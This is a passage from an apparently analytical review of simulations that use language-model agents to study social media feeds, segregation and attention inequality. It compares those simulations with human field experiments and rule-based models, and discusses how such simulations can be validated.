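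Pisani and colleagues' model can't create a tie between a user and an account that the user did not retweet in the previous month. It also overestimates segregation, although its monthly values correlate with the real ones at 0.61. The researchers measure segregation by how much the accounts' audiences overlap, not by party. They also point out that field experiments measure individuals, so no experiment on people can yet show which model is right about the network.

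### More posts from the other party

Favouring posts from the other party had little effect on any of the simulated patterns. An agent reposts at most one of the ten posts it sees, and the half from accounts it follows usually includes a post from its own side, so it can ignore the opposing posts and still have something to repost.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest human experiment. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, from 53.7% of content to 36.2%. Content from the other side rose less, from 20.7% to 27.9% (roughly 55 to 71 views a day), because most of the replacement came from sources that leaned neither way.

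People engaged less with like-minded sources overall, but partly compensated by being more likely to click on, like or share each like-minded post they saw. Their total engagement with posts from the other side rose slightly, though they were less likely to engage with any one post. The experiment had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes, including affective polarisation.

This is the best match between the simulation and people, since both show users favouring their own side when the feed pushes against it. The outcomes are related but different, because the Facebook study counted clicks, likes, comments and shares, while the simulation counted follower ties. People also engaged more with the other side in total, and some of that engagement might turn into new ties over a longer period.

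The personas may also have hidden an effect of the feed. In a study by Michailidis and colleagues, agents that saw a similar feed formed many more cross-party ties after the political sentences were removed from their personas.

### Constructive and hostile posts

The bridging feed was the only change that made the simulated network less segregated. It raised the E–I index from −0.84 to −0.74, which means the share of ties that crossed party lines rose from 8% to 13%. It was also the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisan strength and attention.

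The improvement is probably not just luck, although one of the five base runs also had an index of −0.74. The base runs have a standard deviation of about 0.06, and if the bridging runs vary as much, the two averages differ by nearly three standard errors. The network was still much more segregated than the politically active Twitter users of 2012, whose follows crossed party lines 21–24% of the time.

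Larooij and Törnberg report that bridging came with more inequality because a few high-scoring posts got most of the visibility. Each post has the same score for every reader, so the same posts are favored for everyone. However, the increase in inequality was slight, and the top account had fewer followers than on the base platform. Agents also accepted fewer offers to follow, and lower follower counts raise the Gini coefficient by themselves. Chance alone would give a Gini of 0.23 with an average of 5.9 followers, compared with 0.21 with an average of 6.9.

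Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested nearly the same ranking on people in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 US participants used a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds in the normal order or reordered them in one of five ways.

| Feed | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|
| Favour posts with high Perspective bridging scores | Not significant |
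| The same, and demote toxic or outraged posts | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Add news from reliable, politically varied outlets | −0.044 standard deviations |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| All five together | −0.027 standard deviations |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. The overall effect is equivalent to narrowing the gap between the parties by about 1.5 degrees on the 0–100 feeling scale. The bridging ranking that resembles the simulated one had no significant effect on its own, but Stray and colleagues could not statistically distinguish its effect from that of the version that also demoted toxic posts.

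The treatment is therefore almost the same in both studies, but they share no outcome measures. Stray and colleagues measured feelings, wellbeing and time spent, and did not report who followed whom, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the simulated rise in cross-party ties.

They also dropped one of Perspective's attributes, nuance, because its scores mostly reflected the length of a comment. A simulation that ranks posts by automatic scores inherits errors of this kind, so agents may appear to reward constructive posts when they are only seeing longer ones.

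The feed that aims to appeal to both parties had no significant effect on polarisation in the human experiment. It resembles the bridging feed of Törnberg and colleagues, which improved simulated conversations across party lines. The comparison is again indirect, since conversations can improve without changing how people feel about a party.

Demoting hostile posts has had clearer effects on people. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. Over one week, participants who saw far fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, and participants who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. The intervention didn't significantly change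 how often people reposted or liked posts.

None of Larooij and Törnberg's six changes demotes hostile posts. But Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts did not get more engagement than moderate ones. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and covered only posts that X's algorithm had already chosen. If the finding holds more widely, readers' own preferences may give extreme posts less of an advantage than the idea of partisan amplification suggests.

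### Hidden counts and biographies

Hiding follower and repost counts made agents more willing to follow. They accepted 81.5% of offers, and the average agent gained 1.5 more followers. In their stated reasons, agents often used follower counts to judge how influential someone was, so hiding the counts removed a reason to decline. Inequality hardly changed, because the feed still favoured posts with many reposts.

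Language models may not respond to such numbers as people do. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reruns experiments on human groups with language-model agents. In one, 12 agents judge something in turn, to test whether an initial upvote makes later ratings more favourable, as expected from people. The upvote had the expected effect in 12.5% of tests, the opposite effect in another 12.5%, and no effect in the remaining 75%. The models did much better on some other tasks. For example, people cooperate more when they can change partners, and the models showed this effect 85% of the time. A simulation may therefore predict the effects of some platform changes well and others badly.

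Hiding biographies in the simulation left segregation largely unchanged, because agents sort by party mostly when they repost. In Mosleh and colleagues' experiment, people were nearly three times as likely to follow back a bot that shared their party, which suggests that profiles can matter a great deal to people. The two tests aren't equivalent, because a person followed by a stranger has little to go on except the profile, whereas a simulated agent has already read one of the other user's posts.

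### Adding and moving news posts

In a November 2026 study, Li and colleagues tested three ways to get people to engage with reliable news: adding news posts to the feed, moving them to the top, and showing them as if a celebrity had posted them. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets for 20 steps. Each agent had an age, gender and education level but no political views.

The table compares the share of the feed that was news with the share of the agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows that went to news. The first column is calculated from how much the share of news rose when two or four of the 40 posts became news.

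| Feed | News in the feed | News in agents' engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | about 6.3% | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | about 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Two added, under celebrity names | about 6.3% | 15.0% |
| Two added, near the top | about 6.3% | 40.8% |

Li and colleagues checked only the added posts against people. The benchmark is an experiment by Yu and colleagues, who nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. To compare the two, they divided the rise in the share of news in engagement by the rise in its share of the feed:

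$$\frac{16.29}{11.99} = 1.36 \;\text{(people)}, \qquad \frac{6.55}{4.93} = 1.33 \;\text{(two posts)}, \qquad \frac{10.98}{9.86} = 1.11 \;\text{(four posts)}$$

They describe these ratios as closely aligned. But an agent that picked posts at random would score exactly 1, because news would make up the same share of its engagement as of its feed. The ratio for four posts is closer to that of random picking than to that of the people on YouTube. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Yu and colleagues looked at which videos people watched.

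Moving news to the top had by far the largest effect, but no comparable human experiment exists for this result or the celebrity result. In the unchanged feed, 70% of all engagement went to the first three positions, and the top post got the same engagement whether it was news or not. Li and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may be misleading. People scroll through a feed, while a language model receives all of it as one long text and may give some positions too much weight. Li and colleagues present the simulation as a way to choose which ideas to test on people, and the untested results are useful for that purpose.

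### Are the simulated effects upper bounds?

Larooij and Törnberg made their six changes more extreme than any commercial platform would accept, so they argue that the effects are upper bounds on what would happen in reality. That is true only if agents respond at least as strongly as people and if a stronger version of a change always has a larger effect.

*Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) uses 20,000 agents to re-enact a Facebook experiment that encouraged people to vote, and the simulated effects tend to be larger than the real ones. Pisani and colleagues cite research in which language models predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters, but overestimated the effects.

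However, the voting simulation also understated how much influence spreads between friends relative to the message's direct effect, and a platform-wide change works largely through such indirect effects. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have larger effects if a platform applied them to everyone, partly because politicians, journalists and other authors would adapt to the new rankings. Larooij and Törnberg describe no way for agents to learn which posts succeed and change their style to match, so their simulation leaves out an effect that could be larger than the ones it includes.

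The four simulated feed changes alter only half of each feed, though a platform could alter all of it. Personas with lists of loves and hates may also make agents harder to influence than most people. These limitations could make the simulated effects too small, while the exaggerated responses of language models could make them too large. The results are therefore estimates of unknown accuracy rather than upper bounds.

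Even if a simulation gave an upper bound on the benefits of a platform change, it would not limit the harm. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, bridging raised inequality and the chronological feed strengthened the link between partisanship and attention. Side effects could be worse on a real platform, for example if the people who left after a change were mostly moderates.

A fairer test would repeat a field experiment inside the simulation. Researchers could let the network grow under the popularity ranking, then move a random half of the agents to the chronological feed and compare whom the two halves follow. They could also start with the chronological feed and add the ranking later. If the simulation resembles X, adding the ranking should change whom agents follow and removing it should not. The agents would first need to be able to unfollow accounts, because otherwise old ties would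 survive any change and the asymmetry would be partly built into the simulation.

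## Simple rule-based models that give the same patterns

The model that Pisani and colleagues fitted to Italian retweets shows that a simulated platform can work without a language model. Rule-based models of segregation and popularity are decades older, with agents that follow one or two rules and produce no text. If such models produce the same patterns as a generative social simulation, the patterns alone cannot show that language matters.

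### Segregation from mild preferences

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known of these models in 1971. Agents of two groups live on a grid with some empty squares. An agent moves to a random empty square if the share of its neighbours from its own group is below a threshold. Even with a threshold of 30%, the grid ends up heavily segregated, because each move changes the mix in two neighbourhoods and can push other agents below their threshold.

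Strong segregation therefore doesn't prove strong preferences. But small details matter in these models too. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares versions that differ only slightly in their rules or starting state, and finds that some have no abrupt change in overall behaviour, some have one and some have two.

### Leaving a community when almost alone

*Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026) replaces the grid with a set of online communities. Its agents only follow a rule, although some press accounts describe the work as a simulation with language models. The paper's only language model is a small one that turns real Reddit comments into numbers.

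The simulation has 2,000 agents in 20 communities, each agent with a fixed opinion of 0 or 1. At each update, the program picks an agent and shows it the opinions of ten random members of its community. If at most one of the ten shares the agent's opinion, the agent moves to another community chosen at random. After 100,000 updates, the communities are almost completely sorted by opinion.

The binomial distribution explains why. If a share *p* of the community agrees with an agent, the chance that it leaves is

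$$(1-p)^{10} + 10\,p\,(1-p)^{9}$$

| Split of the community | Chance that a minority member leaves | Chance that a majority member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 60/40 | 4.6% | 0.17% |
| 70/30 | 14.9% | 0.014% |
| 80/20 | 37.6% | 0.0004% |

At an even split, an agent has only a 1.1% chance of leaving. Once chance has tipped a community to 60/40, minority members are 28 times as likely to leave as majority members, and each minority departure makes the split more uneven. If agents left only when none of the ten agreed, the chance of leaving at an even split would be 0.1%, and Törnberg found no such sorting under that rule.

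The title's claim that agents have no preference for homogeneity is fair, since they would be satisfied in a mixed community. But they do dislike being almost alone, and an earlier version of the paper, *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025), calls this a weak homophily preference.

Törnberg also added a "filter bubble" that replaces some of the ten sampled members with people who agree with the agent. This reduced segregation, because agents who meet allies stay. The effect follows almost directly from the rule, since agents guaranteed two allies among the ten never see fewer than two and so never leave. The result depends on people judging a community by what the ranking shows them, and on a threshold low enough for one or two allies to satisfy them.

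Törnberg's evidence from people comes from comments posted from 2008 to 2015 in r/MensRights, a Reddit community that grew more uniform over those years. Törnberg measured how far each user's language in a given month was from the community's average, and whether the user then stopped posting for at least six months. Of the quarter of users closest to the average, 13.5% left, compared with 20.0% of the quarter furthest from it. Each additional standard deviation of distance raised the odds of leaving by about 17%.

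The direction fits the model, but the effect is much weaker than the one driving the simulated cascade. The most distant users were 1.5 times as likely to leave as the closest, while the model's minority members are 28 times as likely to leave as its majority members at a 60/40 split. The two figures measure different things, since unusual language can reflect a different topic or style instead of disagreement. Törnberg acknowledges this and notes that people who stop posting may have lost interest in Reddit. The data don't show whether they joined a more congenial community, which the mechanism also requires.

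This cascade probably cannot explain the segregation on Larooij and Törnberg's platform. One person's exit from a community changes what everyone else there sees, whereas unfollowing someone in a follower network mainly changes one's own feed, so it gives others no reason to leave. The 2025 version therefore argues that a Schelling cascade is unlikely on Twitter or Bluesky, and predicts that such networks will be no more uniform than their users want. Segregation in a follower network needs a different rule, one that acts when people choose whom to follow.

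### Popularity that feeds on itself

In *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert combined preferential attachment, a preference for connecting to popular members, with continued growth of the network. Together, these rules produce a power law in which the share of members with *k* ties falls as 1/*k*³ and a few members become hubs. When Barabási and Albert removed the preference for popular members, the hubs disappeared.

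Another version of the model has a fixed set of *N* members, which is closer to a platform of 500 agents. It produces a power law only early on, because after roughly *N*² steps every member is connected to every other. For 500 agents that would take about 250,000 steps, and the minimal platform stops after 10,000, with about 3,450 follows, so it is still in the early phase.

This version can be compared with the platform directly. An account with no followers could never gain one if popularity were all that counted, so each account needs a small head start *h*. Each new follow then goes to account *i*, which has *k*ᵢ followers, with probability

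$$P(i) = \frac{k_i + h}{\sum_j k_j + Nh}$$

If the head start equals one follower, follower counts follow a geometric distribution. With the platform's average of 6.9 followers, the formula given earlier for posts of different ages gives a Gini coefficient of 0.53, and the top account should have about 50 followers. With Larooij and Törnberg's chronological feed, the Gini coefficient was 0.51 and the top account had 56 followers.

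| | Rule, *h* = 1 | Chronological feed | Rule, *h* = 0.17 | Popularity ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, followers | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Followers of the top account | about 50 | 56 | about 155 | 203 |

The first match may be partly luck, since nothing in the platform requires a head start of exactly one. The second needs a head start chosen to give the right Gini coefficient, and even then the top account is a quarter too small. The popularity ranking concentrates attention on a few agents more than this rule does. *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) offers a possible reason. In its agent-based simulation, ranking by popularity had modest effects on networks like Twitter's but produced winner-take-all attention where any post can reach anyone, as on TikTok. In the half of the minimal platform's feed that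 comes from strangers, any post can also reach anyone.

Such a rule can operate even if agents don't care about popularity. Vazquez (2026) argues in *Local network growth* that preferential attachment is the large-scale result of local steps. Suppose someone picks a random account and then follows one of the accounts it follows. An account with 200 followers appears on a hundred times as many following lists as an account with two, so it is roughly a hundred times as likely to gain the new follower. Discovering authors through reposts works in much the same way. This also explains why hiding follower counts hardly changed inequality on the minimal platform.

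A single rule can produce segregation and unequal attention together. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) describes a growing network in which the chance of following an account depends on both its followers and its group. Multiplying the two gives the simplest version:

$$P(i \to j) \propto h_{ij}\,k_j$$

Here *h*ᵢⱼ is a preference that depends only on the two groups. With equal groups, a preference of 0.92 for one's own side and 0.08 for the other gives 8% cross-party ties, which matches the average on the minimal platform, while popular accounts keep gaining followers. In a similar model, *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) finds that a moderate preference for one's own group lets members of the larger group gain ties faster. The gap shrinks once that preference exceeds 0.8 and closes when the groups separate completely.

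### Opinions and ties that change together

On the minimal platform, an agent's politics are fixed by its persona. Other models let people influence one another while they choose their contacts. In the model of Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, an opinion is a number *x*, with its sign giving the side and its size the conviction. It changes according to

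$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + K\sum_j A_{ij}(t)\,\tanh(\alpha x_j)$$

The first term pulls every agent back towards neutral. The second adds the influence of the agent's current contacts (*A*ᵢⱼ = 1), each of which pushes the agent towards its own side with a force of at most *K*. The parameter α represents how controversial the topic is, and a high value lets even mild opinions have a strong influence. Two agents on the same side make each other more extreme. Agents choose contacts with similar opinions more often, and a few agents are far more active than the rest.

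If the topic is uncontroversial, all opinions fade to neutral. If it is controversial and agents choose contacts at random, everyone drifts to the same side. With a controversial topic and a preference for similar contacts, the population splits into two extreme camps. Leaving that preference aside, Baumann and colleagues derive the value of α at which consensus breaks down:

$$\alpha_c \simeq \frac{1}{(1+r)\,K\,m\,\langle a\rangle}$$

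Here *r* is the chance that influence runs both ways, *m* the number of contacts per active agent and ⟨*a*⟩ the average activity. For the standard settings with *K* = 3, this gives about 0.54. The consensus example has α = 0.05 and the radicalisation examples have α = 3.

The model also reproduces a pattern in Twitter debates on gun control, Obamacare and abortion, where more active users had more extreme leanings. This pattern could amplify partisans, since people who post more also tend to have more followers. The human evidence linking activity to extremity is somewhat circular, because Baumann and colleagues derive both a user's activity and a user's leaning from links to news organisations. The pattern can't explain any follower advantage for strong partisans on the minimal platform, where personas never change and all agents act about equally often.

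The model in *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (Sasahara, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is closer to a real feed. Each user sees the ten latest messages from the accounts they follow, and their opinion moves towards any opinions in them that are already close to their own. The user then reposts a message they agree with or posts their own opinion. Sometimes they unfollow someone who shared a message they disagree with and follow another account instead.

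Sasahara and colleagues replaced each unfollowed account with a random user, a user whose message had been reposted, or a recommended user with similar opinions. All three methods produced segregated camps, so selective unfollowing was enough to cause segregation. Recommendations made the camps form more than twice as fast. Following reposted users produced twice as many closed triangles as random choice and the most pronounced hubs, because users whose messages are widely reposted are the most likely to be seen and followed.

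Sasahara and colleagues also fitted the model to a network of 18,470 Twitter users who retweeted political messages before the 2010 US midterm elections. If a run continues long enough, the model separates the camps completely, unlike the real network. They therefore stopped each run when its segregation matched the real value, so this match is not evidence for the model. The share of closed triangles also matched, and this was a fairer test because the runs were not stopped to match it. But users in the fitted version replaced each account they unfollowed with a random one, which cannot produce hubs, so the test did not show that one version can match both segregation and popularity.

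### Rules for hostile and emotional sharing

Rule-based models match partisan amplification less closely than the other patterns. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi, 2023) presents a model of Twitter with most of its parameters set from French political tweets. Simulated users are more likely to share messages close to their own opinion, and more likely to stop and read negative ones. They unfollow accounts after too much disagreement and replace them with a contact of a contact. A recommender learns which messages each user will probably share and ranks the feed accordingly.

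When the recommender sought only engagement, the most toxic users were more than twice as common among the top 1% by influence as in the whole population. The model represents emotional sharing as a number, the extra attention that people give to negative messages. The result is only partly comparable with that of the minimal platform, because a toxic user need not be a strong partisan. The explanations also differ, since Chavalarias and colleagues blame ranking by engagement, while Larooij and Törnberg found that the link between partisanship and attention became stronger without their popularity ranking.

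### Two odds in place of a language model

A short calculation shows how little is needed to segregate a network like the minimal platform's. Suppose that agents see equally many posts from both parties. They are *a* times as likely to repost a post from their own side as one from the other, and after reposting they are *b* times as likely to follow an author from their own side. For every new cross-party tie there are then *ab* ties within a party, so the cross-party share is

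$$x = \frac{1}{1+ab}$$

For 8% of ties to cross party lines, *ab* must be 11.5, or odds of about 3.4 at each step. Since agents accepted 73.6% of offers overall, they would have to accept about 88% of offers from their own side and 26% from the other. The odds at each step don't look extreme compared with the nearly threefold preference that Mosleh and colleagues measured in people. If agents applied threefold odds at both steps, only 10% of ties would cross party lines. Matching the 21–24% on Twitter in 2012 requires odds of 1.8 to 1.9 per step.

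The averages that Larooij and Törnberg report are not enough to tell how much of the preference for one's own side comes from reposting and how much from following. An agent that reposted its own side 11.5 times as readily and was equally likely to follow anyone would produce the same network. Reposting probably accounts for most of the preference, as the test with hidden biographies suggested.

The calculation also leaves out the effect of the feed. Half of the feed comes from accounts that the agent follows, and these soon belong mostly to its own party. If 8% of the posts in that half and 50% of the posts from strangers come from the other party, the whole feed contains 29% opposing posts. The agent then sees 2.4 times as many posts from its own party as from the other before its preferences apply, so *ab* need only be 4.7, or about 2.2 per step. Because whom the agent follows affects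 what it sees, and what it sees affects whom it follows, a preference weaker than the one Mosleh and colleagues measured produces a network with 92% of its ties inside parties.

### What the language model adds

A language model does more than replace two numbers, because it supplies the odds without the modeller choosing them. Nobody instructed GPT-4o-mini to favour a persona's own party by a factor of three, so the segregation is a finding about how the model responds to personas. But the modeller still influences the odds by writing those personas. When Michailidis and colleagues deleted a few political sentences from them, cross-party ties rose from almost none to roughly the Twitter level, much as they would if *ab* were lowered to about 3.5 in a rule-based model. In a rule-based model, the modeller has to state such a choice openly, and readers can vary it.

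The clearer advantage of language models over rule-based ones is that they produce text. *POSIM* (2026) compares a language-model simulation of public opinion with a rule-based one that draws each agent's actions from its past behaviour. It can apply its measures of content only to the first, because the second produces no content. To include Larooij and Törnberg's bridging feed, a rule-based model would have to assign every post a score, and the modeller would have to guess how partisanship and constructiveness are related.

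Larooij and Törnberg make the larger claim that rules would struggle to capture their loop between reposting and following, because it mixes network structure with culture. Simple rules can capture the structural part. Sasahara and colleagues had users follow people they found through reposts, and hubs and camps emerged. Chavalarias and colleagues added a bias towards negative messages. Rules struggle with the cultural part, such as why one headline provokes anger and another does not, or how a Republican persona rewrites a story meant for liberals. That part could matter a great deal on a real platform, but none of the three patterns measures it.

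Language models also have drawbacks that rules avoid. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that agents run by language models tend to behave like an "average persona", with too little variety. In their rule-based model, Baumann and colleagues could set how unequal their agents' activity was. Rule-based models also take little computing time. Sasahara and colleagues simulated each combination of two settings 200 times, which would be impractical on the minimal platform, where a single run took hours.

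Switching one decision at a time between a fixed rule and a language model would show where language is needed. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) uses a language model to judge which neighbours are similar in Schelling's model and keeps everything else the same. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares language-model agents with rule-based ones in the same model, where the two are expected to agree about as closely as two runs of the rule-based version do. On the minimal platform, researchers could keep the language model for writing posts, use fixed probabilities for reposts and follows, and repeat the six platform changes. If the changes had the same effects, the agents' reading of the posts would have contributed nothing to them. The bridging feed is the most likely to show a difference, because its ranking depends on the content of the posts.

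## How a minimal model can be validated without fine calibration

Language-model agents and a simple model with two fixed probabilities can both produce a network split by party, so matching that pattern can't show which of them resembles the process on a real platform. Closer calibration wouldn't show this either, because a model with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any data. But researchers can still test a simple model in ways it could fail, and most of these tests need no fitting.

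### The case for simple models

Axelrod defended simple models in a 1997 essay, arguing that when a model built from a few assumptions does something unexpected, its maker can trace the result back to one of them. Schelling used a grid model with no data on any city to show that mild preferences for similar neighbors are enough to produce strong segregation.

In 2004, Bruce Edmonds and Scott Moss instead advised modellers to begin with as much detail as the evidence supports, and to remove a detail only after checking that it makes no difference. A modeller who begins with a bare model may leave out something important and never notice.

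Another objection is that many mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. They note that Schelling's model seems to attribute segregation to mutual dislike and leaves out explanations such as structural racism and discriminatory lending.

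The minimal platform in a generative social simulation has few features, but a language model with billions of parameters makes every decision on it. Nobody can trace a surprising result back through those parameters. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such simulations have neither the clarity of abstract models nor the empirical support of data-driven ones.

### Several patterns at once

Many mechanisms can produce the same pattern. Ecologists deal with this problem through pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. The modeller collects several patterns, preferably at different levels, and keeps only the versions of the model that reproduce all of them. Each pattern can be rough, because few wrong models will match the whole set. In *Integrating LLM in Agent-Based Social Simulation* (2025), Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues describe the method as an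 established way to validate agent-based models.

In a model of European beech forest, for example, the modellers required the model to reproduce both the mosaic of patches at different growth stages and the typical layers between floor and canopy. They could then check the model against facts they hadn't used to build it, such as the ages of the canopy trees.

A short calculation shows which patterns are worth adding. Suppose the right mechanism always produces pattern *i*, and a share *q*ᵢ of the rival mechanisms produces it too. If the patterns are independent, matching all of them changes the odds in favour of the mechanism to

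$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \prod_i \frac{1}{q_i}$$

Matching three patterns that 90% of rival models also produce raises the odds that a model is right by a factor of only 1.4, while matching one pattern that 20% of rivals produce raises them by a factor of 5. Segregation and unequal attention are probably patterns that many rivals produce, since rule-based models produce both. They also aren't fully independent, because a single rule that multiplies popularity by party preference produces both.

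On Twitter, retweets are more segregated by party than follows. The minimal platform can hardly reproduce this pattern, because agents there follow someone only after reposting them. Unless agents are more likely to follow an opponent than an ally after a repost, the new follows must be at least as segregated as the reposts that led to them. About one repost in ten is of an author the agent already follows, which is too few to change the result much.

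This test requires no calibration, since the logs of the existing runs contain every repost. If the platform fails it, the reason may be that the agents have no way to follow accounts they would never endorse. People do follow such accounts, perhaps to keep an eye on the other side or because they know the owner offline.

Unequal activity is another such pattern, but the platform can't face this test until its agents differ in how often they post.

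### How researchers have validated their simulations

Larooij and Törnberg searched a bibliographic database in March 2025 and found 209 papers. They screened these, followed up their references, and kept 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact and the stated aim is to simulate human social behaviour. Ten of them simulate conversation or content, ten simulate group dynamics such as conformity, eight simulate the spread of information or norms, and five simulate the structure of a network.

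The table shows how the 35 studies checked their results. Some used more than one main method.

| Compared with | Main method | Supporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known social patterns, without exact numbers | 14 | 6 |
| The judgement of experts, crowd-workers or a language model | 12 | 2 |
| Data produced by people | 12 | 4 |
| Earlier models | 2 | 5 |
| The model's own consistency | 1 | 3 |

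Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether a conversation seems believable, and some of these used a language model as the judge. Most of the 35 studies ran their simulation only once. On the minimal platform, a researcher with only one run might have found no link between partisanship and followers.

A separate review of 21 studies, in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, found that most compare averages with human data and fewer compare the spread. Where researchers did compare the spread, the agents usually varied less than people. The literature is also growing faster than researchers can check it. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year.

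Larooij and Törnberg require that a simulation be tested on the mechanism or outcome it is meant to explain, using evidence from people, and that the result hold over several runs. For a study of feed algorithms, they would therefore look at sharing, tie formation and how users respond to what they see, rather than whether the posts sound human.

Their own minimal platform only partly meets these requirements. They ran it five times and repeated it with other models, but they compared the results with well-known patterns, a check they usually class as subjective in their review.

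Language models are likely to make validation harder than it was for older agent-based models. They are opaque, random and prone to stereotypes, and they can become erratic in situations unlike their training data, which is a serious problem when simulating a platform that doesn't exist yet. In practice, calibration has come to mean rewriting the prompt until the output looks plausible.

Cost also discourages repetition. Larooij and Törnberg consider a small simulation that makes 100,000 calls to a model, each with 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens. At the June 2025 prices of GPT-4.1 nano, one run costs $5. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions of each combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. They estimate that the same test would cost $500,000 on the larger GPT-4.1, but at their own figure of $100 per run, it would cost $100,000.

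Researchers can test a minimal model at low cost. One run of the minimal platform takes about 15,000 calls. If each call uses 1,500 input tokens and 100 output tokens, a run costs about $3 at the nano price. Crossing four personas with seven platform versions takes 280 runs, which cost about $800. Time is a tighter limit than money, although researchers can run several simulations at once.

### The same persona in three formats

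Ye, Cao, Chen and Ferrara tested how much the format of a prompt matters by having two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Every persona described a strategic player trying to maximise its own payoff, and the description was written as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. The researchers ran each version 30 times.

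The 76-point shift mentioned earlier came from OpenAI's gpt-5.2, whose agents cooperated less often with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points with claude-haiku-4-5, 36 with gemini-2.5-flash, and very small with deepseek-v3.2.

The agents also played against a program that always cooperates. Against it, an agent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so its cooperation rate can be calculated from its average payoff. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. This is the largest possible difference, so the table made agents defect every time and the paragraph made them cooperate every time. Agents with the bullet list earned 1.46 points less per round than those with the table, so they cooperated in about 73% of rounds.

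The gap between paragraph and bullet list was about 27 points against a fixed opponent and 76 points when two such agents played each other. Interaction seems to have magnified the effect of the wording, presumably because one defection provokes another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a longer study by the same researchers, reports that interaction can also dampen such effects, depending on the model and the change. Testing one agent on its own is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive a whole simulation will be to such changes.

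Other changes mattered less. Describing the choice in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, made agents more cooperative. Changing how the prompt presented the history of the game usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points.

### What moved a simulated echo chamber

The second experiment by Ferrara and colleagues is closer to social media. It has 100 agents, each with a fixed opinion, on a five-step scale, about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. For 15 rounds they post, repost, reply or do nothing, and they see only posts from their neighbours in a fixed network. The researchers measured how often agents interacted with others of the same stance, using the share of such interactions and the assortativity coefficient.

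| What changed | Assortativity | Same-stance interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting homophily: low, medium, high | 0.142, 0.247, 0.287 | 46.2%, 54.2%, 53.8% |
| Posts in the feed: 5, 10 | 0.247, 0.277 | 54.2%, 56.8% |
| Which side holds the best-connected positions | No significant change | 69.0% to 75.9% |
| Memory: 2 or 4 rounds | No significant change | No significant change |
| Chance of acting in a round: 30%, 50% | No significant change | No significant change |

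The effect of feed size is small, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. With ten tests, the usual correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The change in same-stance interactions meets that threshold (0.003), but the change in assortativity does not (0.014). Feed size is still a concern for the minimal platform, where every version showed ten posts. The null results for memory and activity cover only two values each, and Ferrara and colleagues say these results don't prove robustness.

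They treat a same-stance share above 50% as the sign of an echo chamber, and conclude that the low-homophily network doesn't have one. But 50% is the level expected by chance only for two groups of equal size, and their assortativity measure has three groups (against regulation, neutral and for it). If both measures use the same groups, one can recover the chance level *e* from the same-stance share *S* and the assortativity *r*:

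$$r = \frac{S-e}{1-e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{S-r}{1-r}$$

For the low-homophily network this gives (0.462 − 0.142)/(1 − 0.142), or about 37%. Agents in that network also preferred their own side, but less strongly. Whether a claim passes an audit can therefore depend on a threshold that nobody tested at other values.

### The audit card

Ferrara and colleagues turn their experience into a form with five steps, which they call the Social Simulation Audit Card:

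1. State the claim and what it is for.
2. List the design and wording choices that could affect it, and say for each whether it is part of the social situation or only a matter of implementation.
3. Fix the alternatives, models, number of runs and criteria for success before looking at any results.
4. Report how much each change moved the outcome, with its uncertainty.
5. Label the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

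They ask for stronger audits as claims grow more ambitious. An exploratory study that only suggests a possibility needs a modest check that its result isn't the product of one prompt, run or model. A claim about why something happens needs a stronger audit, and a claim about what a platform should do needs the strongest.

The second step matters most. The starting network is part of the social situation, so if an echo chamber appears only in some networks, the claim holds only for those networks. But if cooperation depends on a bullet list, the claim fails, because the list is an implementation detail.

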